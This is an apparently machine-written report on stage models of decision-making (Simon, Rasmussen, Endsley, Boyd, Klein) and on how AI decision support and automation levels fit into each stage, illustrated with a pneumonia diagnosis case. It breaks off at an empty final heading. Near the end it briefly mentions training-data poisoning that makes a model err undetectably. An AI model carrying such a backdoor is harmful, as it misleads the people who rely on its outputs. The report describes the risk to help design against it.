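# Stage models of decision-making and where AI enters them

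## What a stage model of a decision is

A stage model divides a decision into steps, or into functions that somebody has to perform, whether or not in a fixed order. Researchers have proposed many such models and disagree about how many stages a decision has. In a simple and common version, a person finds out what is going on, works out what it means, and chooses what to do. In *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, De Brito Duarte and Campos (2024) call these three stages situation assessment, interpretation and selection. They credit the scheme to Hoffman and Yates (2005), whose article *Decision making* is about how computers can help people decide.

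*Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Klein and Ernst, 2021), a literature review for the US Army, finds that economists, decision theorists and psychologists of judgement, who study how people pick between alternatives, use "decision" to mean only the act of choosing. Researchers who study pilots and other people working in fast-changing conditions tend to use the word more broadly, including whatever a person does to understand the situation. A stage model assumes this broader sense.

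Dividing a decision into stages mostly helps to diagnose what went wrong. The crew of the warship USS Vincennes believed a passenger airliner was hostile when they shot it down. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher whose work Roth and colleagues review, uses the incident to show how a wrong picture of the situation produces a wrong act. Stricter rules about when to fire on hostile aircraft would do little for a crew that has already mistaken an airliner for one, though someone who knew only the outcome might conclude that the crew had chosen badly.

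### The pneumonia case

A doctor in an emergency department sees a breathless patient. An AI system analyses the chest X-ray and displays a likely diagnosis, pneumonia, and a recommended treatment, antibiotics. The doctor then decides what to do.

Situation assessment here means noticing and gathering the facts that bear on the decision. Interpretation means working out what those facts mean, including the diagnosis and what is likely to happen next. For example, pneumonia, an infection of the lung, could explain breathlessness and a pale patch on an X-ray, but so could heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs. Selection means generating possible actions and choosing among them.

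If this patient has heart failure and no infection but goes home with only antibiotics, the doctor could have gone wrong at any stage.

| Stage | What belongs to it in this case | How the doctor goes wrong | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Temperature, cough, oxygen level, ankles, allergies, the pale patch on the X-ray | The doctor never looks at the patient's ankles, which are swollen with fluid | A fixed routine for examining breathless patients |
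| Interpretation | Whether this is pneumonia, heart failure or something else, and how fast the patient may get worse | The doctor sees the swelling and puts it down to a day spent standing | Practice in weighing rival diagnoses, or a second opinion |
| Selection | Antibiotics, a drug that clears the fluid, another test, a hospital bed | The doctor thinks heart failure more likely, but prescribes antibiotics because overruling the screen means writing a justification | A rule that makes overruling the screen less costly |

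The prescription is the same in each row, but a remedy for the error in one row does not fix the error in another. An examination routine does not help a doctor who saw the swollen ankles but misread them, and a second opinion on the diagnosis does not help one who diagnosed correctly but was put off by the paperwork.

Good outcomes can hide faults in the same way. If the patient does have pneumonia, the doctor who skipped the examination prescribed correctly by luck. Roth and colleagues report Endsley's general point that a person can understand a situation perfectly and still decide badly, or misunderstand it and happen to decide well.

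### Where the lines run

Authors draw the line between assessment and interpretation in different places, which causes more confusion than the number of stages does. Endsley's term *situation awareness* covers perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending them and projecting what comes next, so it spans the first two stages as defined here. The term also refers to a state of knowledge, whereas the stages are activities. Roth and colleagues divide a decision into "front-end" judgement, which includes attending to information and assessing the situation, and "back-end" decision processes, which include setting a goal and finding options.

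De Brito Duarte and Campos use the same three stage names as this report but divide the work differently. Their situation assessment includes evaluating information and setting goals, and their interpretation extends to developing a plan of action. When they write that AI improves the interpretation stage, they mean that it evaluates options and considers possible outcomes. They would therefore class comparing treatments for the breathless patient as interpretation, while this report classes it as selection.

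So two papers can both report that AI helps "interpretation" while one is about diagnosis and the other about choosing a drug. The rest of this report follows the table's usage, with a note where an author's usage differs. Some cases will still be hard to classify. A radiologist sees a pale patch where a novice sees only ribs, so even seeing the patch depends partly on knowing what patches mean. Seeing the patch counts as situation assessment here because two doctors could agree that it is there and still disagree about the disease.

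### The machine's part in the decision

The X-ray software is a *decision support system*, which is software that supplies information, analysis or advice while a person makes the final decision. Other authors define the term more loosely. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, counts any system that supports the process of deciding, and Meyer (2024) includes algorithms that organisations use to replace human decision-makers in some processes. If the hospital let the software issue prescriptions by itself, the software would still fit Meyer's definition but not the one used here.

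A *recommendation* is an output that gives the person a conclusion or an action to accept or reject. Both lines on the doctor's screen are recommendations, but they concern different stages. "Pneumonia is likely" is an interpretation, and "antibiotics" is a selection. Software that only outlined the pale patch would contribute to situation assessment without recommending anything.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a simple model of how people work with AI recommendations. The environment supplies a case, the AI suggests an action, which may be wrong, and the human decides what to do. The environment then returns a reward that depends on the action taken, the best action available and penalties for things like time spent, and the cycle repeats. In the hospital, a patient arrives, the software suggests antibiotics, the doctor prescribes something, and the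 patient recovers or does not. Over many patients, the doctor can learn when to trust the suggestion. The model does not describe how the human reaches a decision, which a stage model tries to do.

The doctor and the software form a *human-AI team*, a person and an AI system that contribute to the same decision. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) writes the team's decision as a function H(X, A; θ_h), where X is the case, A is the AI's advice, and θ_h is the human's internal parameters, roughly what the doctor knows and how the doctor weighs it. H is the human's function, so the team's decision is whatever the doctor does after considering the advice. A team is effective if the human does better with the advice than without it, on whichever measures matter. The paper splits the human's work into two steps. The person first decides whether to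 ignore the advice, adopt it or combine it with their own judgement, and then makes the final decision.

That preliminary choice matters because it is a judgement about the software, separate from the doctor's judgement about the patient. Miller treats the two as related reasoning processes that explain different things. The doctor asks which disease would cause the patient's symptoms, and also what in the image or the computation produced the software's output. Evidence that helps answer one question may not help answer the other. For example, a highlighted region on the X-ray can show the doctor why the software's output was pneumonia without showing whether heart failure would explain the same region equally well.

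### Bias and error

An *error* is a single wrong outcome, such as prescribing antibiotics to this patient with heart failure. A *bias* is a systematic tendency, which can be seen only over many decisions. One bad prescription does not show that a doctor is biased, and a biased doctor may still be right most of the time.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much the two can differ. The 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some themes only seemed to be present. One group worked unaided. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other readings. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

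The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different errors. People in all three recommendation groups accepted a theme on less evidence than the unaided group required, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as the unaided group, but took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 for the group given only a recommendation.

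In a hospital, the same shift would lead to about as many mistakes as before, but more patients would take antibiotics they do not need and fewer would have an untreated infection. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. The unaided participants were strict, so the recommendations made people less strict, which does not mean they became credulous. The participants were also laypeople solving word puzzles. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task shifted just as much, but this does not show that doctors would.

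*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. In the case, the doctor notes a normal temperature and swollen ankles, which both count against pneumonia, but sets them aside because of what is on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

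The resulting errors take two forms. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the software reports pneumonia in a patient who has heart failure and the doctor prescribes antibiotics. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Suppose the same X-ray shows an enlarged heart but the software does not flag it. The doctor, who would have checked the heart shadow if reading the X-ray unassisted, never orders a heart test.

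*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured omission and commission errors separately. Correct alerts from the software cut overall prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without it. This is the more troubling result, because a missing alert gives no sign that anything is wrong. Omission errors were somewhat more frequent than commission errors, but the difference was significant in only one condition, a simple task with interruptions. Commission errors also occur in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated reading of a heart tracing in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

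Neither term identifies the stage at which a decision failed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for confirming evidence, which would be a failure of situation assessment. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission errors as following wrong advice despite having contradictory clinical information. In that case, the clinician already has the facts, so the failure must lie in interpretation or selection. The doctor who never looked at the ankles and the doctor who looked but followed the system's advice have both made a commission error, so counting commission errors cannot distinguish between the two failures.

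*Anchoring* is adjusting too little from the first answer one has seen. A doctor who reads "pneumonia is likely" before meeting the patient, and then finds swollen ankles, may become only slightly less sure of pneumonia when the finding warrants real doubt. Anchoring overlaps with automation bias but does not need a machine, since a remark from the ambulance crew could have the same effect. The doctor's own first impression can also be an anchor. De Brito Duarte and Campos point out that when a recommendation arrives after a person has formed a view, the person tends to accept it immediately if it agrees with that view and keep the view if it doesn't. A hospital that hides the recommendation until the doctor has examined the patient may therefore replace one anchor with another, and it risks a different mistake, in which the doctor rejects correct advice.

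### What the evidence has to settle

One question is at which stages AI helps or harms, and proposals for where to use it already differ. Hoffman and Yates describe computers that integrate and display information to support situation assessment and monitoring. De Brito Duarte and Campos place AI's contribution at the stage they call interpretation. In a thesis on designing AI decision support, Zhang argues that recommendations can be useful but should come toward the end of the process. We cannot choose between these proposals by comparing final accuracy alone, for the reason the word puzzles illustrate.

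It may not be possible to tell the stages apart in real decisions. Herbert Simon proposed one of the best-known divisions. According to *ABI Approach* (2024), he warned that each phase is itself a complex decision process, that activities from different phases can run in parallel, and that a person may return to an earlier phase at any point. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) also describes overlapping phases.

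Roth and colleagues recount an incident that illustrates the difficulty. Three minutes before landing a small force to capture a man in a house, an Army air mission commander saw a wall around the compound that had not been in the pre-flight imagery. Standard procedure was to land outside, but he knew that the soldiers had no ladders and that delay would give the man time to react. He saw enough clear ground inside the wall and landed there. He had noticed a fact when he saw the wall, and interpreted it when he judged that a delay was likely. But when he saw the clear ground *as a place to land*, he noticed a fact and generated an option at once, and it is not obvious that any method could separate the two.

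## The main stage models and the objections to them

Researchers divided decisions into phases long before computers could take part in them. Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976), in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, trace the practice to the philosopher John Dewey, who described five phases of reflective thought in 1910. In his account, a person first leaps to a possible solution, then turns the felt difficulty into a question, forms hypotheses, reasons them through and tests them. Most later models put the solution near the end, and some of the objections to them amount to agreeing with Dewey that a possible solution comes first.

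### From Simon to Boyd

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied organisations, proposed the best-known sequence: intelligence, design and choice. *Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) describes intelligence, in roughly the military sense, as reducing confusing messages from the world to the diagnosis of a problem. People then use the diagnosis to develop alternative solutions, which is design, and analyse these to narrow them to one, which is choice. The emergency doctor with the breathless patient examines and diagnoses the patient (intelligence), thinks of antibiotics, a drug that clears fluid or a hospital bed (design), and picks between them (choice).

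Simon argued against economists who assumed that a decision maker knows every alternative and its consequences and chooses the one with the highest utility. Langley and colleagues object that he still treated thinking as a series of simple, programmed steps and used the computer as a metaphor for it. They admit that this is a caricature of his view, and Simon did warn that the phases overlap and recur.

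Jens Rasmussen, who worked at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, based his model on what people said as they worked. Roth and colleagues describe how he recorded operators starting up a thermal power plant and technicians tracing faults in equipment. Most of the time the workers stated conclusions, such as what state the plant was in, and left out the instrument readings and the reasoning. They went into detail only when something unfamiliar happened. Rasmussen inferred that people mostly respond from experience, and reason step by step when their experience doesn't cover the situation.

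Rasmussen drew the full sequence as a ladder. A worker climbs the left side by noticing that something needs attention, observing it and identifying the state of the system. At the top, the worker considers what that state will lead to and which goal to pursue. The worker then comes down the right side by planning how to reach the goal, picking a procedure and carrying it out. Shortcuts connect the two sides. Someone who recognises the plant's state may know the procedure at once and cross over without weighing any goals, and a driver who brakes at the sight of brake lights crosses near the bottom. Novices follow more of the ladder, as do experts with an unfamiliar problem, though even they may skip steps. Rasmussen described the ladder as a schematic map of mental activities that people could use, so shortcuts are consistent with the model.

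In Endsley's model, perception, comprehension and projection are the three levels of situation awareness. Deciding and acting are separate parts of the model, and some factors affect them directly rather than through situation awareness. For example, rules of engagement can change what a pilot does about an aircraft without changing what the pilot believes about it.

In her later papers, Endsley denied that the numbered levels are a sequence. A pilot who sees two enemy aircraft of a kind that normally flies in threes can infer that a third is hiding nearby, so comprehension supplies an element that perception missed. Goals also direct attention, so a pilot who wants to avoid wires looks for towers near roads. Endsley wrote that readers had misunderstood her 1995 paper on this point. Several of them replied that they had read it correctly and that her theory may have changed since.

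John Boyd, a fighter pilot and military strategist, developed his model in the 1970s to help people decide faster under pressure. In the model, people *observe* what is happening, *orient* themselves by combining what they observe with their background and past experience to form a picture of the situation, *decide* what to do, and *act*. The action changes the world, so they observe again. Boyd thought that whoever repeats this loop faster will eventually leave the enemy reacting to a situation that no longer exists. In a more detailed version of the loop, orientation also affects what people observe, and Boyd considered it the most important step.

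Boyd used the loop to explain why American F-86 pilots did well in Korea against the MiG-15, an aircraft that outperformed theirs on many measures. The F-86's bubble canopy let pilots see more, and its hydraulic controls let them act sooner. The example is more an illustration of the loop than a test of it, since the two aircraft and their pilots differed in many other ways. Roth and colleagues report criticism that the loop is hard to test, that few studies link its use to better performance, and that it suits dogfights better than strategy.

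### Klein's firefighters

Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed city fire commanders about emergencies they had recently handled, and the commanders denied that they had been choosing between options. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) includes Klein's account of the model he built from these interviews, the *recognition-primed decision* model. In this model, an experienced person recognises the situation as a familiar type and therefore knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next and what action is typical.

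In the simplest case, the person carries out the typical action. Given more time, the person first imagines carrying it out in this place and looks for what could go wrong. If the action would work, the person goes ahead. If it would nearly work, the person modifies it, and if it would fail, the person considers the next most typical action. When the situation is unfamiliar or expectations turn out wrong, the person gathers more information and starts again. Throughout, the person is trying to find an action that works, whether or not a better one exists.

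In one of the fires, a commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke at the front. Through a basement window at the side, he saw fire in the laundry chute. He judged that a fire in a vertical shaft was just starting, and sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They reported that the fire had already passed them. Back at the front, he saw smoke coming from under the eaves and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke down the hall. He stopped the attack, ordered a search for people and called for a second unit. The crews got everyone out, although the building burned. He did not compare two plans at either point, and his new plan followed directly from his new diagnosis.

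A group can work in the same way. Staff managing a forest fire planned to move crews along a key road until one staff member noticed that a slight change in the wind would bring the fire across it. They closed the road and used a less convenient one. According to Klein, nobody compared the strengths of the two roads.

### The models side by side

Judith Orasanu and Ute Fischer, who analysed errors by airline crews, divide decision-making into only two parts, assessing the situation and choosing a course of action. The table compares their scheme and the five models with the three stages defined earlier.

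| Model | Situation assessment | Interpretation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Intelligence: taking in messages from the environment | Intelligence: diagnosing the problem | Design, then choice |
| Rasmussen | Noticing and observing | Identifying the state of the system and what it will lead to | Picking a goal, a plan and a procedure |
| Endsley | Perception | Comprehension and projection | Decision, which lies outside situation awareness |
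| Boyd | Observe | Orient | Decide (acting follows) |
| Klein | Noticing the cues that recognition makes important | Recognising the type of situation, with its goals and expectations | A typical action comes with recognition, and imagination tests it |
| Orasanu and Fischer | Assessing the situation | Assessing the situation | Choosing a course of action |

The models differ in where they place the difficult part of a decision. Simon, who studied organisations, gave two of his three phases to selection. Endsley and Boyd had pilots in mind and focused more on how people understand a situation. Klein's model fits the columns worst, because a single act of recognition supplies both the diagnosis and the first option. An experienced emergency doctor may recognise heart failure from the doorway with the right drug already in mind, and it would be artificial to put the two in order.

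### Hoffman and macrocognition

The abstract of Robert Hoffman and Frank Yates's article does not contain the three-stage scheme that De Brito Duarte and Campos credit to them. It lists situation assessment, monitoring and replanning as activities that computers can support. Roth and colleagues' summary of the article is closer to a criticism of stages. They write that decision making is too fluid to be a single event, because people discover and revise their goals as things happen, and options open and close. Sometimes a person invents an option that meets several goals at once, which removes the trade-off. On this evidence, the three-stage scheme is De Brito Duarte and Campos's own reading of the article.

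His position is clearer in his work on *macrocognition*, the study of how people think in demanding work such as nursing, flying or fighting fires. Klein and Wright (2016), in *Macrocognition*, contrast it with the study of components such as working memory, which psychologists usually examine in laboratories. Researchers in this tradition vary in how they list the functions that a person or a team performs. Emily Patterson and Hoffman listed the core functions as detecting problems, making sense of the situation, deciding and replanning, and held that these are cyclic and intertwined. Noticing a problem may lead people to try to make sense of it, which may change their goals and hence the plan.

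So Hoffman proposes functions and rejects a fixed order for them. His reasons are most explicit in the *data-frame* theory of sensemaking, which he developed with Klein and Brian Moon. A frame is whatever a person uses to connect facts, such as a mental map, a diagnosis or an idea of how an enemy fights. People fit facts into the frame, but the frame also determines which facts they look for and count as relevant. A military pilot may take some people on the ground for civilians and then notice that one wears a non-standard uniform. That detail can overturn the interpretation, but only if the pilot knows that uniforms matter here. Klein and Wright conclude more generally that experienced people do not build up from data to understanding, because their understanding determines what counts as data. If so, interpretation cannot begin only after situation assessment ends.

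### Do decisions follow the order?

In 1972, Eberhard Witte, a German management researcher, field-tested what he called the phase theorem to see whether distinct phases exist and whether they follow a simple sequence. According to Mintzberg and colleagues, he analysed the documents left by 233 decisions to acquire data-processing equipment. Witte found many distinct operations at different points in time, but he did not find the expected order, either in the whole sample or among the most efficient decisions. He concluded that people cannot gather information without developing alternatives at the same time, and that they begin evaluating those alternatives immediately.

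This is good evidence against a fixed order of phases in organisations, but weaker evidence about how one person decides. When a company buys a computer, one department may be comparing suppliers while another is still asking what the machine is for. The files would show overlapping phases even if each employee went through the phases in order.

Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret drew on field studies by master's students. Over five years, more than 50 teams of four or five students each spent three to six months studying one organisation. They interviewed the people involved in an important decision, usually when it was finished or nearly finished, using up to 21 guiding questions. The researchers then selected 25 decisions to analyse closely, and two of them independently broke each one down into a sequence of steps. The organisations included manufacturers, service firms, hospitals and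 government agencies. Many of the decisions were slow, and six took more than four years.

Mintzberg and colleagues concluded that these decisions had a structure, though a complicated one. Their model has three central phases (identification, development and selection), three sets of supporting routines and six sets of factors that disturb the process, such as interruptions. The 25 decisions followed seven types of path through the model. One hospital's attempt to introduce a new form of treatment was interrupted six times and branched or looped back five times. The tabulated results show no separate diagnosis step for 11 of the 25 decisions. A regional airline choosing a jet went from recognising a need to searching for aircraft and evaluating them, looping or branching four times.

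People at the airline may have thought about why it needed a jet even though the account of the decision has no diagnosis step. The interviews relied on memory, and the researchers accepted that people had probably left out false starts and unsuccessful steps. A more serious problem is that the students' assignment may have led them to find too much structure. They were told to describe the stages of the decision in enough detail to draw a flow chart, as if they were about to write a computer program, and people with that task will tend to identify separate stages. Langley and colleagues report a more general form of this worry, which Charles Schwenk raised in 1985. Interviewers may ask questions with a stage model in mind, and the people they interview may remember events as more logical and orderly than they were. Both would make the support for stage models look stronger than it is.

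Henry Mintzberg also co-wrote that 1995 paper, and by then he had become much more sceptical. He and his co-authors argued that a "decision" is often hard to locate. Managers deal with many tangled issues over long periods, and tracing one decision back into an organisation is like tracing a breaking wave back into the ocean. They did not claim that every decision is chaotic, and they cited a study by David Hickson and colleagues of 150 decisions in 30 British organisations, which sorted the processes into three modes. One resembled an orderly sequence, another was much more erratic, and the third lay between them. Decisions may therefore vary in how orderly they are.

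Klein's evidence consists of counts of how individuals and small groups made decisions. He and his colleagues went through accounts of difficult incidents, marked each point where someone could have acted differently, and coded how the person handled it. They used interviews in some studies and observation or recorded exercises in others.

| Group | Decision points | Share handled by recognition |
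|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Forest fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The coding rule worked against Klein's hypothesis, because coders classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly. In one check, coders agreed with each other between 87% and 94% of the time. The engineers were under no time pressure and still relied mostly on recognition. The tank platoon leaders, who were cadets in their first ten days of training, relied on it least.

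Klein has since put the figure higher, writing with Wright that the model accounted for 80–90% of firefighters' decisions. Only the first study in the table comes close to that, and it counted every decision point, including trivial ones. The second study counted only non-routine command decisions, and the figure for experts was 58%. Across all six groups, recognition accounts for about 61% of the 453 decision points, although this figure is rough because the studies had different rules for what to count. "More than half, and more for experienced people" is a safer summary than "nearly all". The share also varies with the kind of decision. Forest fire commanders used recognition for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire but for only 39% of organisational ones, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

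Relying on what people say about their own thinking is also a problem. Klein concedes that the commanders may have compared options without being aware of it, or reported their thinking unreliably. He answers that the burden of proof lies with those who think hidden comparisons took place, and that a minute is too short for a systematic analysis. The point about time is persuasive for fire commanders but much less so for engineers. Schwenk's worry also applies here in reverse, since an expert may remember a quick series of steps as instant recognition.

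The US Navy collected another kind of evidence through TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress), a research programme it started after the crew of the Vincennes shot down the airliner. The programme drew on a cognitive task analysis, in which interviewers ask people to describe a real incident and go back over it several times to find out which cues and information they used. The analysts classed 87% of the information transactions in situation assessment, which here includes interpretation, as *feature matching* and 12% as *story building*.

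Feature matching means comparing observations with a known pattern, as when an officer checks a radar contact's speed and altitude against those of an attacking fighter. Story building means putting together an account of how the observations could have come about. Klein gives an example from another incident, in which an Israeli general had to judge an aircraft that had strayed off course, appeared to prepare for landing and then fled west. The general tried and failed to imagine how an innocent pilot could have done this, and ordered the aircraft, which was a Libyan airliner, forced down.

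The Navy figures suggest that even understanding a situation is mostly a matter of recognition. They provide little evidence about order, because they measure the mix of activities within assessment and interpretation, not their sequence. They are also percentages of transactions, not of decisions, so a crew might match features dozens of times and still base its decision on one story.

### The case against stages

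These findings suggest that people often see a situation in terms of what they could do about it, which is a stronger objection to stage models than that people sometimes skip a step. It challenges the assumption that each stage produces something for the next to use, so that facts lead to a diagnosis and the diagnosis to an action. For example, the Army commander saw the clear ground inside the compound as somewhere to land. Rasmussen observed that experienced workers may directly perceive a task to perform, without first noting separate pieces of information. In Klein's model, the typical action is part of what a person recognises. The available actions also determine which facts are worth collecting. A doctor who must either send the breathless patient home or admit her will look for signs that bear on that choice and may ignore others that a textbook would include.

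People can even discover what their problem was by seeing an option. Langley and colleagues begin with a father and daughter who are furnishing an apartment. They try every couch and chair in a large shop and like none of them. Then the daughter spots a black stool and imagines it against the white counter. Within an hour they have chosen a table, chairs, cutlery and a rug to go with it. They had no clear idea of what they wanted until they saw the stool. A shopping trip is not evidence of how hospitals make decisions, but Dewey's leap to a solution describes this sequence, which does not fit easily into Simon's three phases.

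In *Decision Making in Action*, Raanan Lipshitz compares nine models of how people decide in realistic settings and finds that none of them treats a decision as an isolated event. In several, including Klein's, people quickly make a provisional choice and then evaluate it more carefully, roughly reversing the textbook order. One allows for action before thought, since people may act to find out what they believe and want. Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* describes a neuroscience objection from the psychologist Tom James, who disputes the idea that a decision is an intermediate stage between perception and action with a distinct function in the brain. He argues that researchers' methods for studying decisions tend to reflect that idea and then reinforce it, much as Schwenk said of interviews.

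### Functions instead of a timetable

Defenders of stage models can accept nearly all of this. They reply that stages are functions that somebody or something has to perform, in any order and at any speed. The fire commander had to notice the smoke, take it to mean that the fire had spread, and commit himself to a search. He did all three in a moment, but any one of them could have gone wrong on its own. Endsley's later account of her levels and Rasmussen's map both describe stages in this sense. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose stages are the usual starting point for describing automation, also regarded theirs as a useful simplification of overlapping processes.

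Hoffman's co-author, J. Frank Yates, took a similar view. The Association for Psychological Science's *J. Frank Yates and a Decision-Making Theory for the Real World* reports his argument that certain issues come up in every decision and that people always resolve them, if only by default. For example, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics without considering anything else has decided by default to consider no alternatives.

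The reply is a good one, and a stage model without a fixed order is the only version consistent with the evidence. But dropping the order gives up more than the reply's defenders usually admit. A fixed order lets the model predict when advice can influence a diagnosis. If diagnosis comes before the search for options, then a recommended treatment that appears after the diagnosis cannot have influenced it, and a hospital could protect the diagnosis by delaying the treatment advice. Without a fixed order, delaying the advice may not be enough, because a doctor who expects the software to suggest antibiotics may examine the patient with antibiotics in mind. Whether the delay protects the diagnosis then has to be tested by experiment.

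The reply also makes the model very hard to refute. Witte could test the phase theorem because it implied that certain activities would come before others, and his files showed that they did not. But no file could show that a decision lacked a function that people can perform instantly, unconsciously or by default. This is an old complaint. *A Critical Review of Theories of Problem Solving and Decision Behavior*, an MIT working paper, calls Dewey's five phases temptingly simple but almost totally inoperational, meaning too vague to use in research. A list of functions is closer to a set of categories than to a theory. It can be more or less useful, and people can apply it more or less consistently, but it cannot turn out to be false.

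For the study of error, the most important loss is that analysts can no longer use timing to identify where a decision failed. The Army commander could not see everything inside the compound when he chose to land there. He pictured how he would turn the helicopter to give the soldiers a straight path to the door, and what he would do if something on the ground prevented a landing. If he had hit an obstacle, he might have failed to see it, seen it but misjudged its height, or judged it correctly and accepted the risk because he had already settled on the plan. All of these would have happened within the same few seconds, so an analyst would need evidence of what he looked at, what he believed and which other landing places he had in mind to tell them apart.

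## How AI can take part in each stage

Even if stages are functions in no fixed order, a hospital can still ask who performs each one and how much of it the software should do. To help designers answer this, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A designer can automate each class to any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and the levels can differ within one system.

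The first three classes match the three stages closely. The fourth is carrying out the act, which comes after the decision.

| Class of function | Stage | Low level in the pneumonia case | High level in the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Situation assessment | The software sharpens the X-ray, and the doctor searches all of it | The software shows only the regions it rates as abnormal |
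| Information analysis | Interpretation | The software plots the patient's oxygen level over time, and the doctor works out the cause | The software displays one diagnosis |
| Decision and action selection | Selection | The software lists every treatment in the guideline | The software settles on antibiotics |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the act | The doctor types the prescription | The software sends the prescription to the pharmacy |

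None of the four classes clearly covers setting the goal, which Rasmussen put at the top of his ladder. Whether to admit this patient or keep her comfortable at home depends on what she wants, so the doctor needs to know that before judging which treatment is right.

### The ten levels

For levels of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues drew on an older scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised it for people operating undersea vehicles from a distance. In its usual form it has ten levels:

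1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts by itself and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts by itself and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts by itself and tells the person only if its own rules call for that.
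10. It decides and acts without involving the person at all.

The X-ray software is at level 4 because it suggests antibiotics and leaves the prescribing to the doctor. A decision support system, as defined earlier, can reach level 5 at most. At level 6, if the doctor is called away to another patient, their absence counts as consent.

Levels 2 to 4 describe how far the computer narrows the options, and levels 5 to 10 describe how freely it acts on one of them. The scale therefore fits selection and implementation much better than acquisition and analysis. Software that hides half of an X-ray and suggests nothing would be at level 1 for selection but could still determine what the doctor prescribes.

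### Choosing a level

Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging automation mainly by how it affects the people who work with it. Automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and it can add new coordination tasks. In a companion paper, *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman lists four areas to check: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. For example, software that displays a diagnosis may save a doctor some effort, but it may also leave the doctor knowing less about the patient and less inclined to check the diagnosis. After some years, the doctor may become worse at reading X-rays without the software.

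Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action can do, and how easily the system fits with others. A misplaced outline on an X-ray may waste a few seconds of the doctor's time, but a wrong prescription that goes straight to the pharmacy can harm the patient before anyone reads it. The same error rate could therefore justify a high level of automation for acquisition and a low one for implementation. The criteria can also conflict, so a hospital that wants both less work for its doctors and no loss of skill has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

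### What each output does, and how it can mislead

Software takes part in situation assessment mainly by highlighting and filtering, which affect what the doctor sees. An outline around the pale patch draws attention to it, perhaps at the expense of the heart shadow, but the doctor can recover from a bad outline by looking at the rest of the image. Filtering is riskier because if the software passes on only the night's abnormal X-rays, no doctor sees those it wrongly classed as normal. Neither method covers information the software never received, such as the state of the patient's ankles, yet a screen full of marked findings can make the examination feel complete.

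Software can also advise on the search for information. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes early systems, formalised by Moore and Whinston in 1986, that recommend which source to consult next and when to stop. In the hospital, the software might propose a blood test that helps to tell heart failure from pneumonia. If it advises the doctor to stop too soon, the doctor won't examine the patient's ankles. According to the paper, most AI decision support still focuses on the quality of the final prediction.

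At the interpretation stage, the software classifies, summarises or forecasts, which affects how the doctor understands the facts. A classifier can mislead if its list of labels is incomplete. If it can only choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", it cannot report heart failure, and a doctor who reads "pneumonia, 80%" may not realise that heart failure was not an option. Summaries lose distinctions, so that "no fever recorded" may describe a patient with a normal temperature or one whose temperature nobody took. A forecast can be accurate for past patients but wrong for the current one. If doctors usually admitted similar patients, who then did well in hospital, software trained on their records might forecast a low risk. The doctor might then send the current patient home, even though the forecast held only for patients who were admitted.

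When software ranks or recommends options, it affects which ones the doctor considers. If it ranks five antibiotics for a patient who has heart failure, every option on the list treats the wrong disease. Recommending an antibiotic assumes that the patient has an infection, and the doctor may not notice that assumption. Recommendations also depend on value judgements. If the software recommends a hospital bed whenever the risk of collapse exceeds 5%, somebody has decided that this much risk justifies a bed. If the software also carries out the decision, the doctor no longer fills in the prescription form and loses a chance to remember an allergy.

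*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives military examples of errors at different stages. Mistaking a civilian site for a military one and underestimating how many bystanders a strike would harm are errors of interpretation. Recommending an action that escalates a conflict is an error of selection. IAPS presents these as errors that could happen in operations, based on technical faults that researchers have seen in experiments. In one such fault, an adversary corrupts a model's training data, and the model then makes mistakes that are hard to detect.

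### Human biases by stage

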